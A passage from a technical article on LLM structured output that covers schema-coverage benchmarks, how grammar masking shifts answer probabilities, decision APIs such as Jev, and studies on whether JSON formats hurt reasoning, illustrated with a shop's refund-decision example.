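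They measured three quantities. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts and processes without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output then passes a validator. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how reliable an engine is once it has accepted a schema. The table gives empirical coverage, with the compliance rate in brackets, both in percent:

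| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 90 (90) | 38 (38) | 13 (13) |
| Guidance | 96 (98) | 69 (87) | 41 (69) |
| llama.cpp | 95 (97) | 57 (74) | 39 (63) |
| Outlines | 95 (96) | 29 (40) | 3 (6) |
| XGrammar | 93 (93) | 52 (66) | 28 (41) |
| OpenAI | 89 (100) | 12 (92) | 9 (100) |
| Gemini | 86 (100) | under 1 | under 1 |

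The two commercial services rejected most of the harder schemas, but their output nearly always matched the schemas they accepted. Their coverage isn't directly comparable with that of the open-source engines because they ran different models. Outlines scored low mainly because it timed out.

Validating one output per schema can't show whether an engine is exact, since a capable model may write valid output even when the mask is too loose. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has examples of valid and invalid data in 45 categories. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories but let through invalid data in 38. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories but let through invalid data in only 1. Judging the two engines by how many schemas they accepted would therefore favor XGrammar, even though its guarantee is weaker.

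These results are now out of date. Google, for example, has since added support for alternatives, recursive references and numeric limits, according to *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. In their August 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues also tested whether each engine accepted valid JSON data and blocked invalid data. XGrammar handled 100 percent of the samples correctly, llguidance 99.9 percent and Parser Stack Classification 99.6 percent, while Formatron stopped responding on several. Li and colleagues traced their own method's errors to a component borrowed from another engine, which relies on several assumptions, including that every character fits inside one token. Some tokenizers split unusual characters across several tokens, which could matter if the refund answer had a free-text field that quoted the customer.

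The newer test is also easier in one respect. It included only schemas for which a reference parser had classified every example correctly, which excluded schemas with features that are hard to translate. The near-perfect scores therefore show that current engines reliably enforce a grammar once they have the right one, but are weaker evidence that they translate every schema correctly.

For large or unusual schemas, checking the output and retrying may work better than masking. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that popular engines covered as little as 50 percent of 9,558 schemas. On the same schemas, sending the validator's error messages back to the model raised coverage to 95 percent and typically took one to three seconds longer per schema.

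The refund schema is far simpler than any of this. Geng and colleagues excluded GitHub schemas with fewer than ten fields from their experiments as too easy. If the engine exposes its masks, a developer can test every valid answer to the refund schema by checking that the masks allow all three. Testing a few forbidden answers, such as "maybe", "Approve" and an object with an extra field, will show whether the masks are too loose. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that enforcement differs between providers and between versions, so it makes sense to repeat the test after each update.

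### Refusals outside the schema

Commercial models can refuse a request for safety reasons even when the developer has set a schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate `refusal` field. Anthropic returns the stop reason `refusal`, and the text may not fit the schema because the refusal takes precedence. The web request still counts as successful, and the customer pays for the tokens. A program that checks only whether the request succeeded will then try to read a decision that the response doesn't contain.

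Suppose a customer threatens violence in a refund request and the model refuses to answer. The shop's program should record that no decision was made and pass the case to staff. If it defaults to "deny" instead, it rejects the refund even though the model never decided the case. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning can also trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

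A developer who runs an open model with a strict mask won't see refusals. The mask allows only three words, so a model that would have answered "I can't help with this" has to choose one of them, and the result looks like any other decision. The stricter format guarantee therefore removes a warning that the commercial services preserve.

### Four levels of correctness

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on headphones that cost 45 euros and arrived damaged 12 days ago. The policy allows refunds for 30 days, so the right answer is "approve". The shop's schema now has four fields, and the model returns this:

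```json
{
  "decision": "deny",
  "days_since_delivery": 12,
  "reason": "outside_30_days",
  "refund_amount": 45
}
```

| Level | What the check requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parseable | A JSON parser | Pass |
| Schema-valid | The schema | Pass |
| Consistent across fields | Rules that relate the fields | Fail: "deny" comes with a 45-euro refund, and 12 days is not outside 30 |
| Correct | The order record and the policy | Fail: the policy requires "approve" |

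The format guarantee covers only the first two levels. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) combines them in a single score:

json_pass = 1[the response parses] × 1[the response satisfies the schema]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so a response scores 1 only if it passes both tests. The benchmark measures the accuracy of the values separately. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) lists five recent benchmarks that separate format from accuracy in this way.

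Ordinary code can detect an inconsistency from the output alone, but consistent output can still be wrong. If the model had written 41 days and a refund of 0, all four fields would agree, but the decision would be wrong because the order record shows 12 days. A bare `{"decision": "deny"}` has no other field to contradict, so a consistency check can't detect a wrong decision.

Developers can write some consistency rules into the schema. One variant might pair "deny" with an amount of 0, and another might pair "approve" with any positive amount. The mask then prevents the decision and the amount from contradicting each other. But the model writes the decision first, so if it mistakenly writes "deny", the mask forces the amount to 0 and removes a mismatch that could have revealed the error.

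The grammar can also include some facts, if the software knows them when the request arrives. A grammar written in advance can require an order number to have eight digits, but it can't ensure that the order exists. Zhang and colleagues use the term "ghost reference" for a well-formed name that refers to nothing. In one of their tests on database queries, when the grammar accepted any name, all 90 queries named a column that did not exist. Their system adds the real names to the grammar during generation, which raised the share of queries with the expected result from 76 to 100 percent. Across their tests, it generated 11 to 18 percent fewer tokens per second than XGrammar. The shop could list the customer's actual orders as options, although the model might still choose the wrong one.

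Yin Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured the gap between valid and correct output on 300 restaurant orders. The orders included allergies, unavailable dishes and changes that applied to only some of the items. An order counted as correct only if every detail matched, and as unsafe if the model accepted something that the restaurant must not prepare as requested. These are the results in percent, with the schema enforced by the provider:

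| Model | Schema-valid | Correct | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 2.0 | 41.7 |

In one case, a customer with a peanut allergy ordered satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order. In another, a customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen3 ordered both with avocado. The scoring is strict, since leaving out a default size counts as an error, and all four models are weak by current standards. The rates therefore don't predict how a current model would perform, but they show that a model can have a perfect validity score and almost any level of accuracy.

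Enforcing the schema raised Llama's share of valid outputs from 68.7 to 100 percent, but its share of correct orders rose only from 31.7 to 36 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the replies that gained a valid format evidently still had the wrong content. Unsafe orders fell from 13.3 to 8.3 percent. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also finds that errors of meaning remain after masking removes the format errors, and that their extent depends on the model's size.

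### Whether a decision model can hallucinate

TypeSafe claims that its decision model Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true or false depending on the level of correctness that "hallucinate" refers to. In the launch announcement, Almeida lists hallucinations among the things that generated text can contain, alongside chat responses, code and refusals, whereas Jev's possible outputs are fixed in advance. In this sense, a model hallucinates when it produces something outside the options it was given, so the claim is that Jev always answers with one of those options. This is true by design, and Almeida points out that a single counterexample would disprove the related claim that Jev never makes type errors.

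Goedecke uses the word to mean a false answer, and an answer a can be in O without equalling the right answer a*. Goedecke concedes that picking the wrong option is technically just a mistake, since the model has invented nothing. But an ordinary language model with structured output has the same protection against invention, so in Goedecke's view that protection doesn't make Jev any more reliable in practice.

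OpenAI's guide uses "hallucinate" in both senses. It says the model won't hallucinate an invalid option, then warns that a schema can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. For example, a customer might ask the refund service about its opening hours. If the only options were "approve" and "deny", the correct answer a* would not be in the option set O, and the model would have to give a wrong answer.

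TypeSafe's "can't hallucinate" claim is therefore true in the narrow sense, as it would be for any model behind an exact mask. Most readers will probably understand it in the wider sense, in which it is false. Almeida's announcement gives calibrated probabilities as a separate reason to trust Jev, but only tests against known answers can support the claim that they are calibrated.

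## How masking changes the probability of each answer

A mask guarantees the format of an answer, but it can change which of the allowed answers the model is likely to give. At each step, the software blocks the forbidden tokens and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Because it rescales each step separately, the final probabilities of the complete answers can be very different from those the model gave them without the mask.

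### Masking one step at a time

Let h be the prompt and the text so far, p(v | h) the model's probability for the next token v, and A(h) the set of tokens that the mask allows. The software draws the next token from this distribution:

q(v | h) = p(v | h) / α(h) if v is in A(h), and 0 otherwise

Here α(h) is the sum of the model's probabilities over the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete valid answer y:

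q(y) = p(y) / (α(h₁) × α(h₂) × … × α(h_T))

where h₁ to h_T are the successive texts on the way to y.

The natural standard of comparison is the true conditional, which is the model's own distribution given that the answer is valid. The shop would get it by letting the model answer freely many times and keeping only the valid answers:

p(y | valid) = p(y) / p(L)

where p(L) is the total probability of all valid answers. Every answer has the same divisor here, so the ratios between answers stay as they were. Under masking, each answer has its own divisor, which depends on the tokens that lead to it.

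Suppose the shop allows only "approve" and "deny". The model begins with "approve" with probability 0.40 or "de" with 0.60. After "de", it continues with "ny" with probability 0.10 or "pends on the receipt" with 0.90. (The numbers are again invented, the last continuation counts as one token for simplicity, and the model always stops once the answer is complete.) These are the probabilities of each answer, in percent:

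| | approve | deny | depends on the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 40 | 6 | 54 |
| True conditional | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Mask | 40 | 60 | 0 |

The true conditional probabilities are 0.40 and 0.06, each divided by their sum, 0.46. The mask changes nothing at the first step, because both "approve" and "de" can begin a valid answer. At the second step it allows only "ny", whose probability rises from 0.10 to 1, so every answer that begins with "de" ends as "deny". The divisor in the formula is therefore 1 for "approve" and 0.10 for "deny", which gives masked probabilities of 0.40 and 0.06/0.10 = 0.60.

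Before masking, the model gave "approve" almost seven times the probability of "deny". After masking, "deny" was more probable by three to two, because "deny" and "depends" both start with the token "de", and masking gave the probability of "depends" to "deny". Greedy choice makes the error worse. It always takes "de", the most probable first token, and the mask then allows only "deny", so the shop would refuse every such refund request.

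### Possible endings and likely endings

The mask allows "de" because a valid answer begins with it, however unlikely the model is to write that answer. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the rule that would avoid the error. To sample from the true conditional one token at a time, the software should choose v with a probability proportional to

p(v | h) × c(h, v)

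where c(h, v) is the expected future grammaticality, the probability that the model would end up with a valid answer if it wrote freely after v. In the refund example c is 1 for "approve" and 0.10 for "de", so the weights are 0.40 and 0.06, as they should be. Masking amounts to replacing c with 1 whenever it is above zero.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Mixtral, an open model, with a grammar that permits the string 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. They asked the model for a binary string ending in 1. About 90 percent of its strings ended in 1 without a mask, but only 30 percent did with the mask. The model gave 0 and 1 about the same probability as a first digit, and once it had written 0, the grammar permitted only 00000. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out the same case for a model that gives every string the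 same probability. The grammar permits 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

Masking distorts the choice between answers only when their divisors differ. Suppose the output has to begin with `{"decision": "`, but the model's most likely opening is "Sure". The feasible mass at the first token might be 0.01, but every answer starts with the same token, so all their probabilities are divided by 0.01 and their ratios don't change.

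Reddy and colleagues still assign such a step a penalty of log(1/α). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked and unmasked distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They call the sum of these penalties over an answer the projection tax. They worry that the model has to decide after an opening it would hardly ever have written, and that this can shift the probabilities of the answers. This problem is separate from the gap between 13 and 60 percent. Sampling from the true conditional wouldn't solve it, because the true conditional includes the same unlikely opening. The remedy has to make the opening more likely, for instance with a prompt that shows the format. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft before the constrained answer.

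### Accuracy with and without a mask

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a result that seems to contradict all this: masking cannot make an allowed correct answer less likely. They keep the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning already written the same in both conditions, and they assume that the constraint permits the correct answer y*. The formula above then gives

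q(y*) = p(y*) / (α(h₁) × … × α(h_T)) ≥ p(y*)

Each α is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1. The product of the α values is also at most 1, so dividing p(y*) by it cannot make p(y*) smaller. The probability rises if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step on the path to y*.

The proof covers sampling, but greedy decoding has the same property. If each token of the correct answer was the most probable one without the mask, it remains the most probable after the mask removes some of the other tokens.

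Nothing in the proof depends on y* being correct. For any wrong answer w that the schema permits, the same steps give

q(w) = p(w) / (α(h₁) × … × α(h_T)) ≥ p(w)

with the α values now taken along the path to w. Masking therefore raises the probability of every allowed answer or leaves it unchanged, and the increase comes entirely from the invalid answers. If "approve" is the correct decision in the refund example, the outcomes in percent are:

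| | No mask | Mask | True conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 | 87 |
| Valid but wrong | 6 | 60 | 13 |
| Visible failure | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy hasn't fallen, as Nguyen and colleagues prove. But all the replies that the shop's software would have rejected as malformed are now refusals that look normal. If "deny" were correct, the same mask would raise accuracy from 6 to 60 percent. The proof doesn't establish how many of the formerly malformed replies become right answers and how many become wrong ones, which in this example depends on how the words happen to be spelled.

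This result is consistent with that of Park and colleagues because the two papers compare masking with different baselines. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with an unmasked model whose invalid replies count as wrong, and Park and colleagues compare it with the model's preferences among valid answers. Masking scores 40 percent, the same as the first baseline and far below the second, which scores 87 percent.

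Which comparison matters to the shop depends on the cost of a visible failure. Let f be that cost, such as the cost of an employee's time to read the case, and let w be the cost of a wrong decision. If masking turns a share s of the failures into wrong decisions and the rest into correct ones, it saves money only when s × w is less than f. In the example, s is 1, so masking loses money whenever a wrong refusal costs more than a staff review. If a wrong refusal costs ten times as much as a review, masking saves money only when more than nine in ten of the converted failures become correct decisions.

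The result also doesn't apply when the list leaves out the correct answer, such as "escalate" here, or when the constraints are on the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues show that constraints on reasoning can help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning they remove. In their experiments on eleven open models, accuracy was the same or higher with masking than without it when the prompt and format were the same.

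### Sampling from the true conditional

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, the familiar loop that validates each unmasked answer and resends the request if the answer is invalid. Its results follow the true conditional distribution exactly, and in the example it takes about 2.2 calls on average. A developer who replaced this loop with a mask, expecting only to avoid retries, would see approvals fall from 87 to 40 percent. Rejection sampling becomes impractical when valid answers are rare.

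Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking but records how much probability the masks remove. Suppose the first run produces "deny" and reveals that only a tenth of the probability after "de" leads to a valid answer. On the next run, ASAp gives "de" a weight of 0.60 × 0.10 instead of 0.60, and the chance of "deny" drops to 13 percent. Longer outputs require many runs, but the estimates of c never fall below the true values and improve with each sample, so the results converge on the true conditional probabilities.

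However, Park and colleagues acknowledge that ASAp's first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking. This makes ASAp a poor fit for atomic decisions. The shop needs one answer per customer, and each new message changes all the probabilities, so ASAp would have to start learning again every time.

Sequential Monte Carlo works on several partial answers at once. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways to approximate the true conditional during generation. In its basic form, the software gives each partial answer a weight and multiplies it by the feasible mass at every masked step. It then copies the partial answers with high weights and drops those with low ones. Of ten partial answers to the refund request, about four would start with "approve" and six with "de". After the next step, the four still have a weight of 1 each, or 4 in total, and the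 six have a weight of 0.10 each, or 0.6 in total. "Deny" therefore gets 0.6/4.6, or 13 percent. The shop pays for ten runs instead of one, and with so few runs the split between "approve" and "de" will often differ from four to six by chance.

Methods differ in how they recover when the model picks a token that breaks the format. Masking goes back one step and ASAp goes back to the beginning, according to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024). That paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token where the model's prediction was uncertain. In the refund example, the model might start to write "depends", go back, and write "approve" instead. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. The software starts from one valid answer and repeatedly proposes another, accepting or rejecting each proposal by a rule that brings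 the results closer to the true conditional distribution over time.

All of these methods add time to every request. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking on their formula and database query tasks. Their method, SHIM, learns the correction beforehand. They had the model write 1,000 unmasked answers for a grammar and recorded which were valid. They then trained a small statistical model to estimate c from the next token and the current state of the parser and lexer. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. The mask stays in place, so the output is still guaranteed to follow the required format.

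SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. Its divergence from the true conditional was roughly four to five times lower than masking's and about ten times lower than ASAp's. ASAp therefore diverged more than masking despite taking longer, so a method guaranteed to converge eventually can still be far from its target in the first few samples.

SHIM's estimate depends on the state of the grammar and not on the customer's message, which is a weakness for refund requests. If "de" usually leads to "depends", SHIM lowers the probability of "de" for every customer, even one whose purchase is two years old and for whom the model would almost certainly have written "deny". Özgü and colleagues accept this approximation because it makes the correction fast.

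Tuccio and colleagues change the model itself through training, which adds computation during training but none per request. Their method rewards valid outputs that are likely under the original model and from which that model could reconstruct the input. Across three tasks and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this improved greedy constrained decoding by 9.8 points on average. The reward for reconstruction would probably help little with a refund decision, since nobody could reconstruct a customer's message from the word "deny".

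Their paper also gives a reason to be careful with reported probabilities. Rescaling hides how unlikely a path was, so an answer that the model would hardly ever write can have a high probability after masking. In the refund example, a log of the masked probabilities would show 0.60 and then 1.00 for "deny", but not the original 0.10. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the best, would also pick "deny" if it ranked answers by the rescaled probabilities, even though "approve" has the higher original probability, 0.40 compared with 0.06.

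Some methods for speeding up decoding have the same bias. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) finds that, with a grammar mask, speculative decoding also samples from the step-by-step distribution rather than the true conditional distribution.

### One token for each option

When the list of options is short, the software doesn't need these methods, because it can compute the true conditional probabilities directly. It appends each option to the prompt, reads the model's probability for each of the option's tokens, multiplies them, and divides by the total for all options. For the refund request, the products are 0.40 for "approve" and 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 for "deny", which become 87 and 13 percent after the division. The server can process the options together in one batch. An exact result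 would also include the other ways of splitting a word into tokens, such as "app" followed by "rove", but the usual split normally has nearly all the probability.

Giving each option a single-token code, as Goedecke suggests, is even simpler. The prompt lists "A: approve", "B: deny" and "C: escalate" and asks for only the letter, so one forward pass gives all three probabilities. Masking happens at only one step, so it divides each option's probability by the same number, and the result equals the true conditional probability for that prompt. A reply that begins "depends" no longer adds to the probability of "deny".

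Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, used this method to make two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, answer the same questions as Jev. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a prompt with the facts of the case in JSON, the question, the options with their codes, and an instruction to reply with the code only.
2. Use letters for choices, "Yes" and "No" for yes-or-no questions, and digits for ratings, skipping any code that the model's tokenizer would split.
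3. Run one forward pass, with the model's reasoning mode turned off.
4. Read the probabilities of the codes and rescale them to add up to one.

Before rescaling, the valid codes received a median of 0.997 of Qwen's probability and 1.000 of Gemma's, and at least 0.93 for 99 percent of questions. Rescaling therefore changes very little when prompts are this clear.

The allowed options' total probability before masking is worth logging for every request, because rescaling removes it. An option with a final probability of 0.50 may have started with 0.49 out of 0.98 or with 0.005 out of 0.01. In the second case, the model would almost certainly have written something else without the mask, perhaps a refusal or a question for the customer, and the shop would do better to treat the reply as a visible failure.

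Goedecke mentions another shortcut for long options, generating only the first token of each option as long as these tokens differ. In the refund example, the first tokens "approve" and "de" differ, but reading their probabilities would give "deny" 60 percent, most of which belongs to "depends". Using a separate code for each option avoids this risk.

Codes can also cause problems. They slightly change the prompt, so the model's probability for "A" may differ from the one it would have given "approve". The model also has to match each letter to the right option. The codes shouldn't have meanings of their own. Deußer and colleagues first used numbers as option keys in their tests of Jev, but stopped after the key "36" appeared in a question about which element has atomic number 36. In some models, a letter with a space before it is a different token from the letter alone, so a developer should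 check which one the model produces.

### What Jev and the Decisions API return

Commercial decision models offer the same kind of readout as a service. A request to Jev contains a state, which is text or JSON describing the case, and one or more named questions. Adapted from an example by Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, a refund request could look like this:

```json
{
  "state": {
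    "message": "The headphones arrived with a cracked case.",
    "days_since_delivery": 12
  },
  "questions": {
    "decision": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "How should the shop handle this request?",
      "criteria": {
        "approve": "The policy clearly allows a refund",
        "deny": "The policy clearly rules out a refund",
        "escalate": "Staff need to look at the case"
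      }
    },
    "damaged": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Did the item arrive damaged?"
    }
  }
}
```

"Noul" is Jev's name for a yes-or-no question. According to Deußer and colleagues, a "choice" can have up to 255 options, a "score" can have 2 to 10 described levels, and Jev returns a probability for each option or level.

Choices and scores also come with a confidence value. For K options with a highest probability of p_max, Jev's documentation gives the formula

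confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

The confidence value is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With three options, a top probability of 0.50 becomes a confidence of 0.25, and 0.98 becomes 0.97. The confidence value only rescales the top probability, so it gives the shop no additional evidence that the answer is right.

OpenAI's Decisions API has nearly the same design. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists three answer types: the probability that a condition is true (a predicate), a choice from the developer's options, and a score on ordered levels. Developers can send text, images or JSON, with up to 400 questions per request. Mynavi News (2026) gives the example of a shop that sends a product photo and asks for the probability of visible damage, a choice between return, exchange and repair, and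 a rating of how severe the damage is.

*OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives an example in which a customer complains about being charged twice and the service picks the billing department, reporting a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. These values fit Jev's formula for four options, since (4 × 0.95 − 1)/3 is about 0.93. One example isn't enough to establish that OpenAI uses the formula.

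According to the same article, a score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities, so it can fall between two levels. Different probabilities can also produce the same score. If damage levels 1 and 3 each have a probability of 50%, the score is 2, the same as if level 2 had a probability of 100%. A program that acts on severity should therefore also use the probabilities of the individual levels.

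Jev answers the questions in a request independently, so their answers can conflict. In the example above, Jev might give a high probability for "approve", based on damage, and a low one for "damaged". Separate probabilities also don't show how likely two things are to be true together. If Jev gives 0.70 for "the item is damaged" and 0.70 for "the policy covers it", the probability of both could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70. Multiplying them to get 0.49 assumes that the two are unrelated. When the shop needs to know whether both are true, it should ask that as one question.

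Little is public about how Jev computes its numbers. Almeida names a new architecture, a "parallel sampler" and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but the launch announcement doesn't explain how they work. TypeSafe has not released the model's weights and, according to Hume, refuses to share its research. Deußer and colleagues could not rule out that Jev's training data, which are private, included some of their test questions.

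Hume sent Jev about 10,000 requests and looked for clues to its design in how response times changed with input length and in the effect of reordering the questions. Hume thinks Jev is most likely an ordinary language model that stops after reading its input. In this design, the model processes the state once, and each question uses the result in a separate branch, without access to the other questions. At the end of each branch, a small added component called a readout turns the model's internal representation into one probability per option. Hume considers the shared processing and direct readout much better supported than the guess that Jev activates only part of its network for each input.

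If Hume is right, Jev uses a readout trained on the outcomes of decisions, so it has no text distribution for a mask to distort, unlike an open model with letter codes, which uses probabilities learned while predicting text. The quality of Jev's readout would depend entirely on its training, which outsiders can't inspect. Goedecke suspects that much of Jev's advantage comes from producing one token per question, but also expects a model trained only for structured output to outperform a general model converted to produce it.

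OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says that the API uses GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI открыла новый API*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the team reconfigured Luna for speed and lower cost instead of building a specially calibrated model, and that it plans specialised training later. UA.News, summarising the same TechCrunch article, says that the team "retuned" Luna to speed it up. OpenAI has not explained whether it gets the probabilities from option codes, a separate readout or something else, or whether it adjusts them afterwards.

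The most useful number missing for the shop is the feasible mass, which is the total probability of the permitted answers before masking. With an open model, the developer can see that it was only 0.46 and send the case to staff. The documented responses from Jev and the Decisions API contain only probabilities for the listed options, so the developer can't make this check.

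## Letting the model reason before the constrained answer

Suppose the shop adds a JSON schema to its refund prompt and the decisions get worse. The cause may be the prompt, because the model now has to follow a schema as well as the refund policy. It may be the mask, because it changes the probabilities of the answers. Or the schema may leave no room to reason, so the model has to write "approve" or "deny" before it has compared any dates.

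An experiment can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Running the same prompt with and without a mask measures the effect of the mask. The effect of the prompt can be measured without a mask, by comparing a prompt that asks for JSON with one that doesn't. The dispute over whether formats harm reasoning began with experiments that changed several things at once.

### The 2024 dispute

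*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models, all now old, included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B. The reasoning tasks were solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models answered in prose, in a format that the prompt requested, or in a JSON mode that enforced valid JSON.

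On the mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75 percent when answering in prose, 65 percent when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49 percent when the prompt also specified the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76, 75 and 49 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89 percent throughout. In classification, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better, and it clearly helped Gemini choose among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some selection errors. A refund decision is also a choice from a list, so the shop's case is closer to classification than to mathematics.

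The prompt and the reasoning both differed across these conditions. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reason field in every response, so it answered without reasoning, while the prose version reasoned first. Claude 3 Haiku's mathematics score fell from 87 to 23 percent when the prompt specified the fields, but 60 percent of its JSON answers to these problems couldn't be parsed, which probably explains much of the drop. Parsing errors don't explain every drop, because Llama made almost none on the last-letter task in JSON and still scored 38 points lower than in prose.

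The company .txt, which makes Outlines, published a reply the same year, *Say What You Mean*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the company attributed the drop to unfair comparisons between constrained and unconstrained settings. Some of Tam and colleagues' own results also weaken the case against schemas. With OpenAI's schema enforcement, GPT-4o mini scored 92 percent in mathematics, compared with 95 percent when it answered in prose, and 86 percent on last letters, compared with 83 percent in prose.

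### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran the same prompts with and without a mask. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in prose, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They counted correct answers even if the format was broken. Across six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and only 3 of those 39 showed it solely with the mask.

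This comparison kept the prompt the same but not the reasoning, because each model wrote new reasoning inside the required format. In 71 percent of cases, the structured answer was shorter than the prose answer to the same question. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. Part of the effect that Lee and colleagues attribute to the prompt may therefore come from a loss of reasoning.

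Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and enforcing JSON didn't hurt them much either. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the mask enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think the model's training on structured output covered JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars.

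Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, disputes that commercial models are immune. In Fan's view, writing a complicated format takes up some of a model's capacity, which matters only when the task already needs most of it. Fan gave models 100 of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark with three prompts. One briefly asked for step-by-step thinking. Another specified a long JSON answer with fields for the known values, the approach, the steps and their verification. The third asked for the same analysis in prose, to control for the length and content of the instructions. These are the results in percent:

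| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Much of Haiku's loss came from the token limit. Haiku reached the limit of 2,048 tokens in 49 percent of its JSON replies, and its accuracy rose to 84 percent when Fan raised the limit to 8,192. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit and gained only about two points from a higher one, so it must have lost accuracy for another reason. On easier school problems, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than four points. This fits a causal analysis that Fan cites, in which Yuan and colleagues found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

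Fan's experiments did not use a grammar mask, so they don't measure its effect. The models' reasoning also differed between conditions. Sonnet's apparent immunity is uncertain because it scored 60 and 63 percent in two later runs with the full JSON schema, down from 93 percent originally. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, which outsiders can't check. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on competition problems, but the difference is only seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance.

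### Holding the prompt and the reasoning equal

Nguyen and colleagues, whose proof about masking the previous section covered, ran the fairest test of the mask. Ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters solved mathematics and last-letter problems with and without a mask, using the same prompt and expected format. In one design, the model reasoned freely in a first call, and a second call turned that reasoning into an answer. Both conditions used the same reasoning, and every model was more accurate with the mask.

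Most of the improvement came from ruling out impossible answers. In the last-letter task with four names, the answer must have exactly four letters. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before a JSON answer, it scored 53.6 percent both without a mask and with a mask that enforced only the JSON format. It scored 71.0 percent when the mask also required four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". The four-letter rule changed the answer to "oyaa".

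Some of the larger gains depend on strict scoring. Masking raised Gemma 2 9B's score in school mathematics from 0 to 86.7 percent when the model had to reason inside JSON, because almost none of its unmasked replies were bare JSON. Nguyen and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if the model wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code block or wrote prose before it. Masking would bring a much smaller gain if a program removed this extra text before scoring.

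The four-letter rule also helps because it contains information about the correct answer. The refund list doesn't, since "approve", "deny" and "escalate" are all possible for every customer. The refund case is closer to a small test in which four Qwen models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. A mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

### A test that blames the mask

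Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on 500 competition mathematics problems. Asking for JSON cost six open models at most 5.2 points, but adding a mask to the same prompt cost another 9 to 28. The table compares these results with the same paper's stricter scores for models that received only instructions about the format, all in percent:

| Model size | No mask, correct in any format | No mask, correct and valid | Mask, correct |
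|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 3B | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
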